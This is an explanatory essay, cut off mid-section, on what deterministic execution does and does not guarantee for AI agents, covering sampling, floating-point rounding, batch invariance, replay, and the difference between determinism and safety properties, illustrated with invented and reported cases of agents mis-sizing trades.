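# What deterministic execution guarantees when the plans come from a stochastic model

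## What counts as deterministic in an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model proposes actions and ordinary software carries them out. The language model is a large statistical program that has learned to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. The software acts on some of the model's output, for example by looking up an order, issuing a refund, editing a file or sending an email. The model may propose different actions when given the same request twice, but the software can usually carry out a given proposal the same way every time.

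Programmers call a process deterministic when the same inputs always give the same output, and stochastic when chance affects it. An AI agent combines a stochastic model with software that can be made deterministic. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a test of an agent can pass in one run and fail in the next even though nobody has changed the agent. The developer then cannot tell whether the failure comes from a defect, chance, or something in the agent's environment. This is a reason to make at least the software deterministic, though how much that helps depends on how the software and the model fit together.

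### One turn of an agent

Suppose a customer writes to a shop about a refund for order A173. The shop's program sends the model a text containing the customer's message, the conversation so far, the refund policy and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes. The model cannot directly access the order database. In the sequence that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, the application sends the request together with the tools, receives a tool call, runs the matching code itself, sends the result back in a second request, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. A tool call is only structured text containing the name of a tool and some arguments.

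A plan is an action, or a series of actions, that the model proposes. The executor is the software that carries out the plan. The environment is everything outside the model and executor that affects the run, such as databases, websites, clocks and other services.

How does the plan come about? A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidates. The token for looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case to a human 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. (Real models split such names into fragments, so the choice really falls at the first fragment that differs.) A formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p:

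p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the order lookup has a probability of 63.7%, escalation 20.2%, clarification 14.2% and denial 1.9%. With the same scores, the lookup's probability rises to 86.9% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at a temperature of 2.

The program then draws a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator. The generator's output looks random, but a starting value called the seed determines all of it. The program lays the four probabilities end to end and picks the token whose range contains the number. A number below 0.637, such as 0.5, selects the lookup and sends the agent to the order database. A number between 0.637 and 0.839, such as 0.7, selects escalation and sends the customer to a human. At temperature zero, the program skips the draw and takes the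 highest-scoring token.

The chosen token joins the text, the model computes new scores, and this repeats until the tool call is complete. The program reads the call, the executor runs it, and the result ("delivered on Tuesday", say) joins the text for the next round. Hydari and Iqbal write the loop as state, output, action, observation, new state. Because each round starts from the state the last one produced, small differences can grow. In another of their examples, the agent writes a database query for active records in one run and for active and pending records in another. The two queries are nearly the same as text, but they return different records, and everything the agent does next depends on those records.

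The full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one run is its trajectory.

### Where two runs can part

Sampling from the model is the obvious source of nondeterminism. Two customers can send the same complaint, and one gets an order lookup while the other gets a human, only because the sampler drew a different pseudo-random number.

The logits themselves can also shift, because computers round as they calculate, and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. This usually does no harm, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the last digits determine which one ranks first. A different graphics processor, driver or software library can be enough to change those digits, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

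Server load can also change a model's answer. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the rounding, so the same question may get different answers at quiet and busy times. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an analysis that names this varying load as the main reason nearly all such services give differing answers to the same question.

Tools and the environment can make two runs differ even when the model's output is identical. An agent that looks up parcel A173 might find it in a van on Monday and on the doorstep on Tuesday. Hydari and Iqbal observe that a seed cannot keep a database row fixed or prevent a timeout. They also draw attention to the program that assembles the prompt. If it fetches an updated refund policy for the second run, the model receives a different prompt even though the customer typed the same words.

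Last, the provider may change the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that a company can put a new version behind an unchanged name. Providers' practices vary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given model ID (the learned numbers that define the model) stay fixed. But it may still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Some of its older short names also point to whichever dated version is newest. According to the schedule in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on November 30, 2026. Requests to it on the company's own platforms now fail, so earlier agent runs on that model cannot be repeated there at any setting.

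Many people first try setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw but leaves everything else on the list. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, responses at temperature zero are "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which describes a planning aid for agents, notes that commercial services do not guarantee outputs that are identical bit for bit, even at that setting.

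The remedy is also becoming unavailable in the newest models. Anthropic removed the temperature parameter from the October 21, 2026 version of its API and advises developers to steer the model through the prompt instead. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to delete the parameter whenever reasoning is on, which it always is in GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide.

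### Deterministic given which inputs?

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a deterministic step as

s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)

which means that the same state s and the same input x always lead to the same next state. The formula is harmless until someone asks what belongs in s and x. Then it turns out that nearly anything can pass as deterministic, or fail to, depending on the list.

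A claim that an agent is deterministic is incomplete until it specifies the inputs, because the same machine can be deterministic given one set of inputs and random given another. A model's choice of token is random if the inputs leave out the internal state of the random number generator. If they include that state, along with the weights, the text, the decoding settings and the details of the arithmetic, the choice is a fixed function of its inputs, as Hydari and Iqbal show. Similarly, a tool that reports the weather in Paris may always return the same answer for a given city and moment, but it will not do so for the city alone.

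A claim of determinism must also specify which outputs have to match. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed repeated runs of agents on invented financial tasks at IBM. One agent, built on the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, handled 50 faulty data records three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the records, but called the same tools in the same order all three times on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, every run ended in the decision to quarantine the record, but only the first run also called a tool that escalates the matter to a human. The three runs were the same for someone who reads only the final label, but not for the person who handles escalations.

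Mandl and colleagues would decide beforehand which properties matter to the work that follows, and count two results as equivalent when they agree on those. That seems right, though the difficulty then lies in choosing the properties. Even with that settled, agreement across a few runs doesn't prove that the next run will agree. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three independent runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs only about 43% of the time.

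### Four claims that share a word

People who call an agent deterministic may be making any of four claims, which differ in what must match and what may vary.

| Claim | What has to match | What then repeats | What may still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic executor | The plan and the state of the environment | The action and its result | The plan |
| Deterministic inference | Weights, input text, decoding settings, random state, arithmetic | Every token the model produces | Tool results, and so the text of later rounds |
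| Replayable record | The stored run and the surrounding software | The software's path through that run | What the model and tools would return today |
| Deterministic whole system | The request and the starting state of everything that bears on the run | The whole trajectory and its outcome | Nothing |

Deterministic executors are common and fairly easy to build. *Belief-State Engine* describes a related component that sits beside a language model and is deterministic up to rounding. The paper therefore attributes any variation between runs to the model and the test environment's random seeds. This helps researchers trace the source of a difference, but the plans still vary from run to run.

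Deterministic inference covers only the model. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate it with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, an early language model, which run on a CPU with the same seed and should produce identical text. Sampling stays on, but both copies receive the same random draws. If the two copies were connected to a live order database and queried it an hour apart, their first tool calls would match, but their second might differ if the parcel had moved in the meantime.

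A replayable record requires neither of these properties. Software can produce one for any run, however erratic the model, by storing enough of the data that passes through it, and some workflow engines do this routinely. A layperson probably takes "deterministic" to mean that the whole system is deterministic, which is by far the hardest to achieve because the environment is one of the system's inputs. A shop can freeze a copy of its database for a test, but it can't control what its customers do.

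### Replay and rerun

On Monday the agent looks up order A173, finds that the parcel is lost and refunds 40 dollars. On Wednesday an engineer wants to know why.

She can replay the run to see how Monday's refund came about. She starts the surrounding software again and feeds it the model outputs and the database answer that it stored on Monday. If the record is complete and the software unchanged, the program takes the same steps and reaches the same refund, without calling the model or making a second payment. Or she can rerun the agent with a live model and live tools. By Wednesday the parcel may have turned up, or the model may happen to choose escalation, and the run may end without a refund. A single rerun shows her only one thing the agent might do now, and she would need many to learn how often it does it.

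The meaning of "replay" is not settled. Khatchadourian uses it for any repeated execution under stated conditions that someone then compares with the record, including fresh runs of the model against stored tool answers. In those runs, the agent may make a tool call that it did not make before and that has no stored answer, so the experimenter needs a rule for unmatched calls.

The engineer can't use either procedure to determine whether the shop should have paid the 40 dollars. All four kinds of determinism are about whether something stays the same, while harm depends on what the action does. The two can be connected at the executor, where proposals become actions. Mandl and colleagues note that variation in a model's output may have no effect while the output is only a proposal; the trouble starts when something acts on it. They would let the model's work vary freely up to that point,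 then apply a check with a fixed rule. Hydari and Iqbal also want software to validate actions and arguments before execution, especially where money, customers or security are at stake. If a fixed rule that blocks every refund above a limit protects the shop, the protection comes from what the rule blocks, since an executor that pays every refund it receives is just as deterministic as one that refuses the bad ones. This leaves open whether making the executor deterministic makes harm less likely or only makes runs repeatable.

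## A trading order executed exactly as planned

A customer asks an AI agent to sell $1,000 of Acme stock. The shares trade at $190, so the right order is for a little over five shares. Instead, the language model copies 1,000 into the quantity field, and the agent sells 1,000 shares for $190,000. The Microsoft engineers Chawla and Koul (2026) invented this case in *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* to show how an agent can do serious damage while all of its ordinary software works correctly. The broker's server replies within 30 milliseconds with the code 200, the standard web response for a successful request. Nothing triggers an error or an alarm, because the broker received a valid order and filled it.

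### Where the mistake was

Chawla and Koul built a small agent that makes this error. A language model plans the trade, a tool called place_order carries it out, and a second model call writes the reply to the customer. They wrapped each step in code that records its inputs and outputs, so anyone can trace the sale backwards. The tool received an order for 1,000 shares and sold 1,000 shares. One step earlier, the model received a request that gave the amount as $1,000 and wrote a tool call with a quantity of 1,000, so the plan was already wrong when it reached the tool.

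They still made the repair in the tool, arguing that developers can control which proposals the tool accepts but not what the model will propose next. They added a guardrail and fed the recorded bad order to the repaired tool, which blocked it. They did not specify the guardrail's rule, and a good one is harder to write than it may seem because the tool receives little more than a stock symbol and a quantity. An order for 1,000 shares is right for a customer who wants to sell 1,000 shares. To catch the mistake, the tool needs either a limit on order size or the dollar amount the customer asked for.

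Human traders make the same mistake. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the value into the field for the number of units. The order system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), limits that no trader could override stopped $248 billion of the basket, and later controls suspended most of the rest. The trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

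A second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), looked at why so much got through. The system showed the trader 711 alerts in one window, and the trader could dismiss most of them without reading them. It had no fixed limit on the total value of a basket, although the bank's New York desk had one. Such a limit would have stopped the whole basket, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). Neither account suggests that the order system behaved erratically. It processed a wrong instruction as designed, and the loss depended on which limits its designers had built in.

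In February 2026 an AI agent made a similar error with real money. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash describes giving an agent a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of a token and sending it to strangers who begged online. Then its session crashed, and the new session had no record that the wallet already held about 52 million of these tokens. The agent bought another $300 worth, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase, and sent all of it, worth roughly $450,000. The developer first suspected an attack, but the transfer had gone through just as the agent ordered it.

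### How much of the variation comes from the plan

Some invented numbers help to separate the planner's contribution from the executor's. Suppose that 2% of the plans for the Acme request contain the mistake and that the other 98% sell exactly $1,000 of stock (the broker allows fractions of a share). The price stays at $190. Call the plan P and the amount sold Y. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, splits the variance of Y in two:

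Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | P)] + Var(E[Y | P])

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The executor term, E[Var(Y | P)], measures how much the outcome varies when the executor carries out the same plan repeatedly, averaged over the plans. The plan term, Var(E[Y | P]), measures how much the average outcome differs from one plan to another.

If the executor is deterministic and the environment is fixed, each plan has only one possible outcome, so the executor term is zero. The plan term stays. The average sale is 0.98 × $1,000 + 0.02 × $190,000 = $4,780, and the plan term is

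0.98 × (1,000 − 4,780)² + 0.02 × (190,000 − 4,780)² ≈ 700 million

in squared dollars. Its square root, the standard deviation, is $26,460. A perfect executor therefore still gives a $190,000 sale in 2% of runs, or one run in fifty.

We can compare this executor with two slightly unreliable ones. The first loses a random 1% of the orders it receives, and the second sends 1% of them twice.

| Executor | Executor term (millions) | Plan term (millions) | Total (millions) | Runs that sell $190,000 or more |
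|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out every order once | 0 | 700.1 | 700.1 | 2% |
| Loses 1% of orders | 7.2 | 686.2 | 693.4 | 1.98% |
| Sends 1% of orders twice | 7.2 | 714.2 | 721.4 | 2% |

With either unreliable executor, the executor term is only about 1% of the total variance, so eliminating it would leave nearly all of the variation in place. The table also shows that the executor that loses orders has a *lower* total variance than the perfect one, because it occasionally loses a bad order. That doesn't make it a better executor, because variance doesn't measure harm. If the planner made the mistake every time, a perfect executor would sell $190,000 in every run and the variance would be zero.

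A deterministic executor guarantees an executor term of zero only when the environment is fixed. If the price is equally likely to be $188 or $192 when the order arrives, the same plan can bring in different amounts, so the term is no longer zero. With these numbers the change is tiny, about 80,000 squared dollars against 700 million, but it could be much larger in a volatile market.

Most agents make several decisions in a run. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, derives a version of the formula for many steps, as part of a study of how to train models on long tasks. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1. Q(s, a) is the score to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual, and V(s) is the score to expect from state s before the agent has chosen. The policy variance σ²(s) is the variance of Q(s, a) over the actions that the model might choose in s. Step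 t, with reward r_t, then adds

C_t = E_a[Var(r_t + V(s_{t+1}))] + σ²(s_t)

to the variance of the score, on average over the states that the agent might be in. The part with V(s_{t+1}) comes from the surroundings, which may respond to the same action in different ways. It disappears when the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state and reward. What remains is

Var(score) = Σ_t E[σ²(s_t)]

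and all of that comes from the model's choices. For an agent, the next state depends on the executor and on the environment, so both have to be deterministic before the simpler formula applies.

Suppose an agent makes three decisions in a row, each with a 2% chance of a mistake that ruins the run. It scores 1 if all three are right and 0 otherwise, so it succeeds 94.1% of the time and its score has a variance of 0.0553. The three decisions contribute 0.0181, 0.0184 and 0.0188 of that variance. A deterministic executor in a fixed environment adds no variance, but it doesn't stop the planner's errors from accumulating.

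Li calls the states where a lot of variance enters critical forks. If the model takes the rarer of two options with probability ε, and the options differ in value by Δ, the fork contributes ε(1 − ε)Δ². With ε = 0.02 and Δ equal to the $189,000 difference between the two sales, this gives the 700 million from before. A choice between two equally polite replies to the customer contributes nothing, even if the model is evenly split between them, because the outcome is the same. The formula helps decide which kinds of randomness deserve attention, since text that varies a lot may be harmless, and an agent whose text hardly varies may still have a single rare fork that loses a lot of money.

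Removing the executor term has a practical benefit, even though the term is small here. Li points out that when the environment is also stochastic, a bad result may come from the model's choice or from what happened afterwards. Telling these apart requires repeating the run from the same state with the same action. A deterministic executor in a fixed environment makes those repeats unnecessary.

### Fixing the planner as well

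If the planner causes nearly all of the variation, it could be made deterministic too, so that each request always gets the same plan. This would change which requests fail and how often each one fails, but not necessarily the overall share of failures.

Suppose 1,000 customers each have a standing instruction, worded in their own way, and the agent carries out each instruction 50 times. With a random planner that errs independently in 2% of tries, the chance that a given customer suffers at least one bad order in k tries is

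1 − 0.98^k

The chance of at least one bad order is 2% for one try, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. After fifty rounds, about 636 of the 1,000 customers have had a bad order. With a fixed planner that gets 2% of the instructions wrong, the same 20 customers have a bad order every round and the other 980 never do. The expected number of bad orders over the fifty rounds is 1,000 in both cases.

Both planners succeed 98% of the time, so the success rate alone cannot distinguish them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately by taking the share p of runs that succeed on each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The random planner would score about 0.92 and the fixed one 1. An agent that failed every task in every run would also score 1. The paper's safety score is one minus the product of the probability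 of a violation and its average severity. If a $190,000 sale counts as a violation of the highest severity, both planners score 0.98. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability average because an average can hide rare catastrophes when most behaviour is good.

Whether the share of failing requests stays at 2% depends on how someone makes the planner deterministic. If every request has its own permanent seed, about 2% of requests get a bad random draw and keep it. Temperature zero always takes the highest-scoring token, so it would remove the error if every request had the same 2% chance of the wrong quantity. But if one request in thirty is worded confusingly and gets the wrong quantity 60% of the time, while the rest are always fine, sampling afresh gives an error rate of 2% and temperature zero raises it to 3.3%, because every confusing request then fails. Real planners probably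 receive some requests of each kind. Chawla and Koul have the confusing kind in mind when they warn that a model at temperature zero will repeat "the exact same logical error".

Consistent failures are easier to deal with in some ways. If a customer complains after the first bad order, an engineer can reproduce the fault at will, and a repair made that day prevents the other 49. With the random planner, a bad order is little help in predicting the next one, and an engineer who retries the request will see it work 98% of the time.

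On the other hand, retrying doesn't help when the planner is fixed. Taking a majority vote on the quantity across three independent draws from the random planner would reduce the error rate from 2% to about 0.12%, but three draws from the fixed planner would be identical, so a vote would change nothing. *Stochastic CHAOS* uses the term "collapsed failure" for a problem that a model gets wrong when it always takes the top token but gets right in at least one of several random samples. On a set of school maths problems, a large share of the stronger models' failures were of this type, often with as few as eight samples. A correct sample only helps if something can recognise it among the wrong ones. The paper also argues that deterministic inference makes an exploit more dependable for an attacker. For example, a sentence that makes a fixed planner sell too much stock will do so every time.

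### Properties of one run and properties of two

The examples so far suggest that an agent can be deterministic without being safe. The precise reason, according to computer scientists, is that determinism and safety are different kinds of property.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a run as an infinite sequence of states. (A run that stops just repeats its last state forever.) A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all of its possible runs belong to the set. A safety property is one that forbids some bad event. Formally, P is a safety property if, for every run σ that is not in P,

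there is a point i such that, for every continuation β, the run σ[..i]β is not in P

where σ[..i] is the run up to point i. In other words, whenever a run breaks the rule, there is a moment by which it has broken it, and nothing that happens later can put it right. "No run sells more than $2,000 of stock" is a safety property. The run in the demonstration breaks it when the broker fills the order, and buying the shares back afterwards doesn't change that. A single run is enough to show the violation, and a judge needs no information about any other run.

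Nobody can see from a single run whether an agent is deterministic. The run that sold $190,000 could have come from an agent that always does this or from one that does it 2% of the time. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced their title's term for properties that belong to a system's whole set of runs. One of their examples is observational determinism, a rule from computer security under which secret data must not affect what an ordinary user sees:

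for all runs t and t′: if t[0] =_L t′[0], then t ≈_L t′

Here =_L means that the user cannot tell the two starting states apart, and ≈_L means that the user cannot tell the two runs apart. If the comparison instead covers an agent's stated inputs and outputs, the formula defines determinism given those inputs. The bad event is now a *pair* of runs that start alike and then differ. Clarkson and Schneider call the property a 2-safety hyperproperty because refuting it takes two runs.

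It is easy to build a system that has one of these properties and lacks the other. Let executor A sell whatever quantity the plan contains. It is deterministic given the plan and the price, and it breaks the $2,000 rule whenever the planner makes the mistake. Let executor B keep a running total and refuse any order that would take the run's sales above $2,000. It splits the orders it accepts into smaller ones at random, so the same plan leads to a different series of trades each time. B is not deterministic, but it keeps the rule in every run, even with an erratic planner. (It would still let through a plan that sells ten shares instead of five, since the rule doesn't cover that.)

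An engineer who fixes a random system's choices removes some of its possible runs. If all of the runs were safe, the remaining ones are too, so the system keeps any safety property it had. If some were bad, the result depends on which runs the engineer removed, and the only remaining run may be a bad one.

Fixing a program's random choices can even destroy some guarantees. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them at random. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If the choice is fixed so that the program always outputs the secret bit, anyone who sees the output learns the secret.

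A safety property is also much stricter than a low error rate, because even one bad run in a million violates it. "At most 2% of runs sell too much" describes the runs as a group, like Clarkson and Schneider's example of a limit on the mean response time over all runs. A bank may accept such a limit on spelling mistakes in its letters, but it would probably want a safety property for orders of $190,000.

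### The argument from testing

The best defense of determinism is that it makes software much easier to test and to prove correct. Suppose an executor mishandles a certain plan in 2% of runs. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault must run that plan 149 times. If the executor is deterministic and the environment is fixed, one run is enough. Even *Stochastic CHAOS*, which opposes deterministic inference as a general goal, grants that it is extremely valuable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that an old fault has not come back.

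Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software. The agency has a separate target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, so it evidently doesn't expect determinism alone to prevent catastrophes.

Proof can go further than testing because it can cover every plan at once. The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. For executor B, the invariant is "total sales so far are at most $2,000". It is true before the first order, and B refuses any order that would break it. The invariant therefore holds for any series of plans, regardless of the planner's randomness, which is about the strongest guarantee an executor can provide.

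That proof does not depend on determinism. B splits its orders at random, and the proof still holds because no split raises the total. Determinism does shorten a proof by leaving fewer possible steps to check, and in a complicated executor this may decide whether anyone manages to write it. Developers can also use an invariant to prove determinism itself, in a separate proof. As Clarkson and Schneider explain, they can treat two copies of the system as one larger system and show that the copies never diverge.

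Testing relies more heavily on determinism. If a deterministic executor passes a test, the result holds whenever the same plan arrives in the same environment. To extend it to a new plan, the tester needs a reason to think the executor will treat both plans alike. Chawla and Koul's test established that their repaired tool blocks an order for 1,000 shares at $190, but the tester has to know the tool's rule to tell which other orders it would block. If the tool refused every order worth more than $2,000, it would also block an order for 2,000 shares at the same price. If it refused every order for more than 500 shares, it would pass the same test but let through an order for 400 shares, worth $76,000.

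A change in the environment can have the same effect. An executor that refuses orders for more than 100 shares limits a mistaken sale to $19,000 when a share costs $190, but allows one of $500,000 when a share costs $5,000.

Usually, no short rule connects how a planner handles one request to how it handles the next. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that models which look perfectly reliable on standard wordings of an instruction fail at substantial rates on paraphrases and reordered versions. Rabanser and colleagues test for this by dividing an agent's success rate on harmlessly reworded requests, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", by its success rate on the originals. A fixed planner may handle "sell $1,000 of Acme" correctly every time and get "take a thousand out of Acme" wrong every time. Repeating the first request a thousand times would not show how the planner handles the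 second.

Testers can still use statistics to learn something about requests they haven't tried. If they pick 149 different requests at random from those customers actually send, and the fixed planner gets all of them right, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 2% of such requests. The same calculation works for a random planner with one try per request, so determinism gives no advantage. The calculation also assumes that future customers will send the same mix of requests. A bound of 2% is little reassurance when each failure means selling $190,000 of a customer's stock by mistake. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 requests without a single error.

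Separate tests of the planner and the executor may also miss a fault between them. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its trading systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. Something similar could easily happen with the Acme agent. A test of the planner might check that it picks the right tool, the right stock and the number the customer mentioned, and a test of the tool might check that it sells exactly the quantity it receives. Both tests would pass, but the agent would still sell 1,000 shares.

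## One prompt answered a thousand times

A language model can give different texts for the same request even at temperature zero, where it ought to be a fixed planner. Horace He tested this for Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

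All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two continuations differed little in meaning, but from there on the model was continuing two different texts. The eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72. When the lab replaced some of the programs that do the model's arithmetic and repeated the test, all 1,000 answers were identical.

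### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it goes from left to right, it first gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. The second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010:

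(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), though the two are always equal in ordinary arithmetic.

Real formats keep more digits than this, but sometimes only a few more. Language models commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format with between two and three decimal digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. The two small numbers add up to just over half that gap, so a computer that adds them first rounds the total up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the total stays at 1 because each is too small to change it. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven decimal digits, both orders give the same result in this case.

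The number of possible results grows quickly with the length of the sum. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them in each order. It got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. A model computes its logits through a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms, so changing the order of addition can slightly change the logits.

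### Why other people's requests matter

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores that calculate at the same time. NVIDIA's A100, for example, has 108. Many of the programs that run on a GPU, called kernels, add up a long list of numbers to get a single total. This operation is called a reduction.

Providers process requests in batches to make good use of the hardware. When the batch is large, each core can add up one list from beginning to end. With a small batch, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each list among several cores and then combines their partial totals. In the three-digit example, a single core working from left to right gets 1,000. If one core takes the 1,000 and another adds 4 and 4, the combined total is 1,010.

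The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server's load therefore affects the order in which numbers are added, the order affects the rounding, and the rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

The lab demonstrated the effect of batch size separately. It multiplied one row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, then multiplied the same row again as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the first row's result, but the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each number in the results is a sum of 4,096 products that can each reach a million. The difference isn't random, because running the script again on the same machine gives the same two results.

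Yuan and colleagues show how a small shift in probability can change an answer when two words are nearly tied. In one BF16 run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answer continued differently. The probability of "know" had dropped by about three percentage points, far more than a change in the last digit, because rounding differences can build up as numbers pass through the model's layers.

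A shift of this size would leave most tokens unchanged. In the refund example, it would change nothing at temperature zero, because looking up the order had a probability of 63.7% and escalation had 20.2%. Rounding mainly affects a plan when two actions have nearly equal probabilities, or when two words earlier in the text do and they lead to different actions. A model that reasons at length before it calls a tool has many chances to reach such a near-tie.

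A server like this is deterministic given every request in the batch, but not given the customer's own request alone.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on unmodified versions of two widely used inference programs. Nearly all the models gave bitwise identical results on repeated runs when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs were fixed. Different physical cards of the same type also gave identical results. The number of other requests in the batch could affect the result, but their content never did. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number stopped mattering while the model was reading the prompt. While it was writing its answer, however, longer texts made two batch sizes less likely to give the same result.

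### The usual explanation

Many programmers had a different explanation, and Willison writes that he had been led to believe it too. It also starts from rounding, but attributes the variation to the timing of the GPU's cores. If 100 cores each add one number to a shared total as soon as they are ready, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first, and the total can change from run to run. GPUs have an instruction called an atomic add that works this way. It guarantees that every number is added, but not in any particular order. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of addition to the scheduling of threads (the parallel strands of a computation), and the lab quotes a sentence from their paper as an example of the mistake.

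The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, with many cores working in parallel, and every result was identical, bit for bit. If the explanation were right, the results should often have differed.

This is possible because the kernels that run a model rarely need atomic adds. There are usually enough separate totals for every core to have its own. When there aren't, a kernel can split a list of 100 numbers into five lists of 20, then add the five partial totals in a fixed order, regardless of which core finishes first. According to the lab, the forward pass, the computation that turns a text into logits, typically contains no atomic adds. NVIDIA also offers a summing routine that follows a fixed order by default. Programmers can switch it to a faster mode that allows atomic adds, but the total may then vary slightly between runs.

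The timing of the cores does affect results in some places, especially in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large Chinese model, traces most of this variation to the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model's weights. Cankaya also found an exception in ordinary inference. He tested a version of Qwen3-8B with its weights compressed into small integers, and repeated runs differed with a kernel that unpacked the weights using atomic adds but were identical with another kernel. So the lab's statement about the forward pass describes common practice, and someone who needs a deterministic engine still has to check which kernels it uses.

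The correct diagnosis makes the problem easier to solve, because engineers only have to keep the order of each sum the same at every batch size. They don't have to control when each core finishes.

### Three repairs

A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on how many others share the batch. Operations that handle each number separately are usually batch-invariant already. The lab had to fix the three that add numbers up: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

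Normalisation rescales a list of numbers x so that their typical size stays about the same from layer to layer. The version in these models computes

y_i = w_i · x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_n²) / n)

where the w_i are learned weights. The order of addition matters in the sum of squares. The simplest repair is to give each list to one core, whatever the size of the batch. Small batches then leave some cores idle, but they involve so little work that the delay may not matter much.

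A matrix multiplication kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each core a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers in tiles of 128 by 128 makes only 64 tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy. Standard kernels may then split individual sums among several cores. For small batches, they may also switch to different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order internally. The lab used one tile size and one instruction for every batch. This made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's library, with the largest slowdowns at very small batch sizes.

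Attention was the hardest operation to fix. A model uses it to draw on earlier tokens when computing the next one, so its sums get longer as the text does. The engine caches intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed so it doesn't have to recompute them.

Some kernels handle the cache and the new tokens separately. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Handled separately, the cached tokens take up three blocks and the new ones two, with the last block of each half full, whereas all 128 tokens together fill exactly four blocks. The sums are split at different points, so they can round differently. The lab therefore adds the new tokens to the cache before attention starts, which gives the kernel the same layout every time.

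The other difficulty is that a long text may occupy only a few cores unless the kernel splits its sums. Kernels usually calculate how many pieces would fill the GPU, then divide the text evenly. A text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two of 500 on a busy one.

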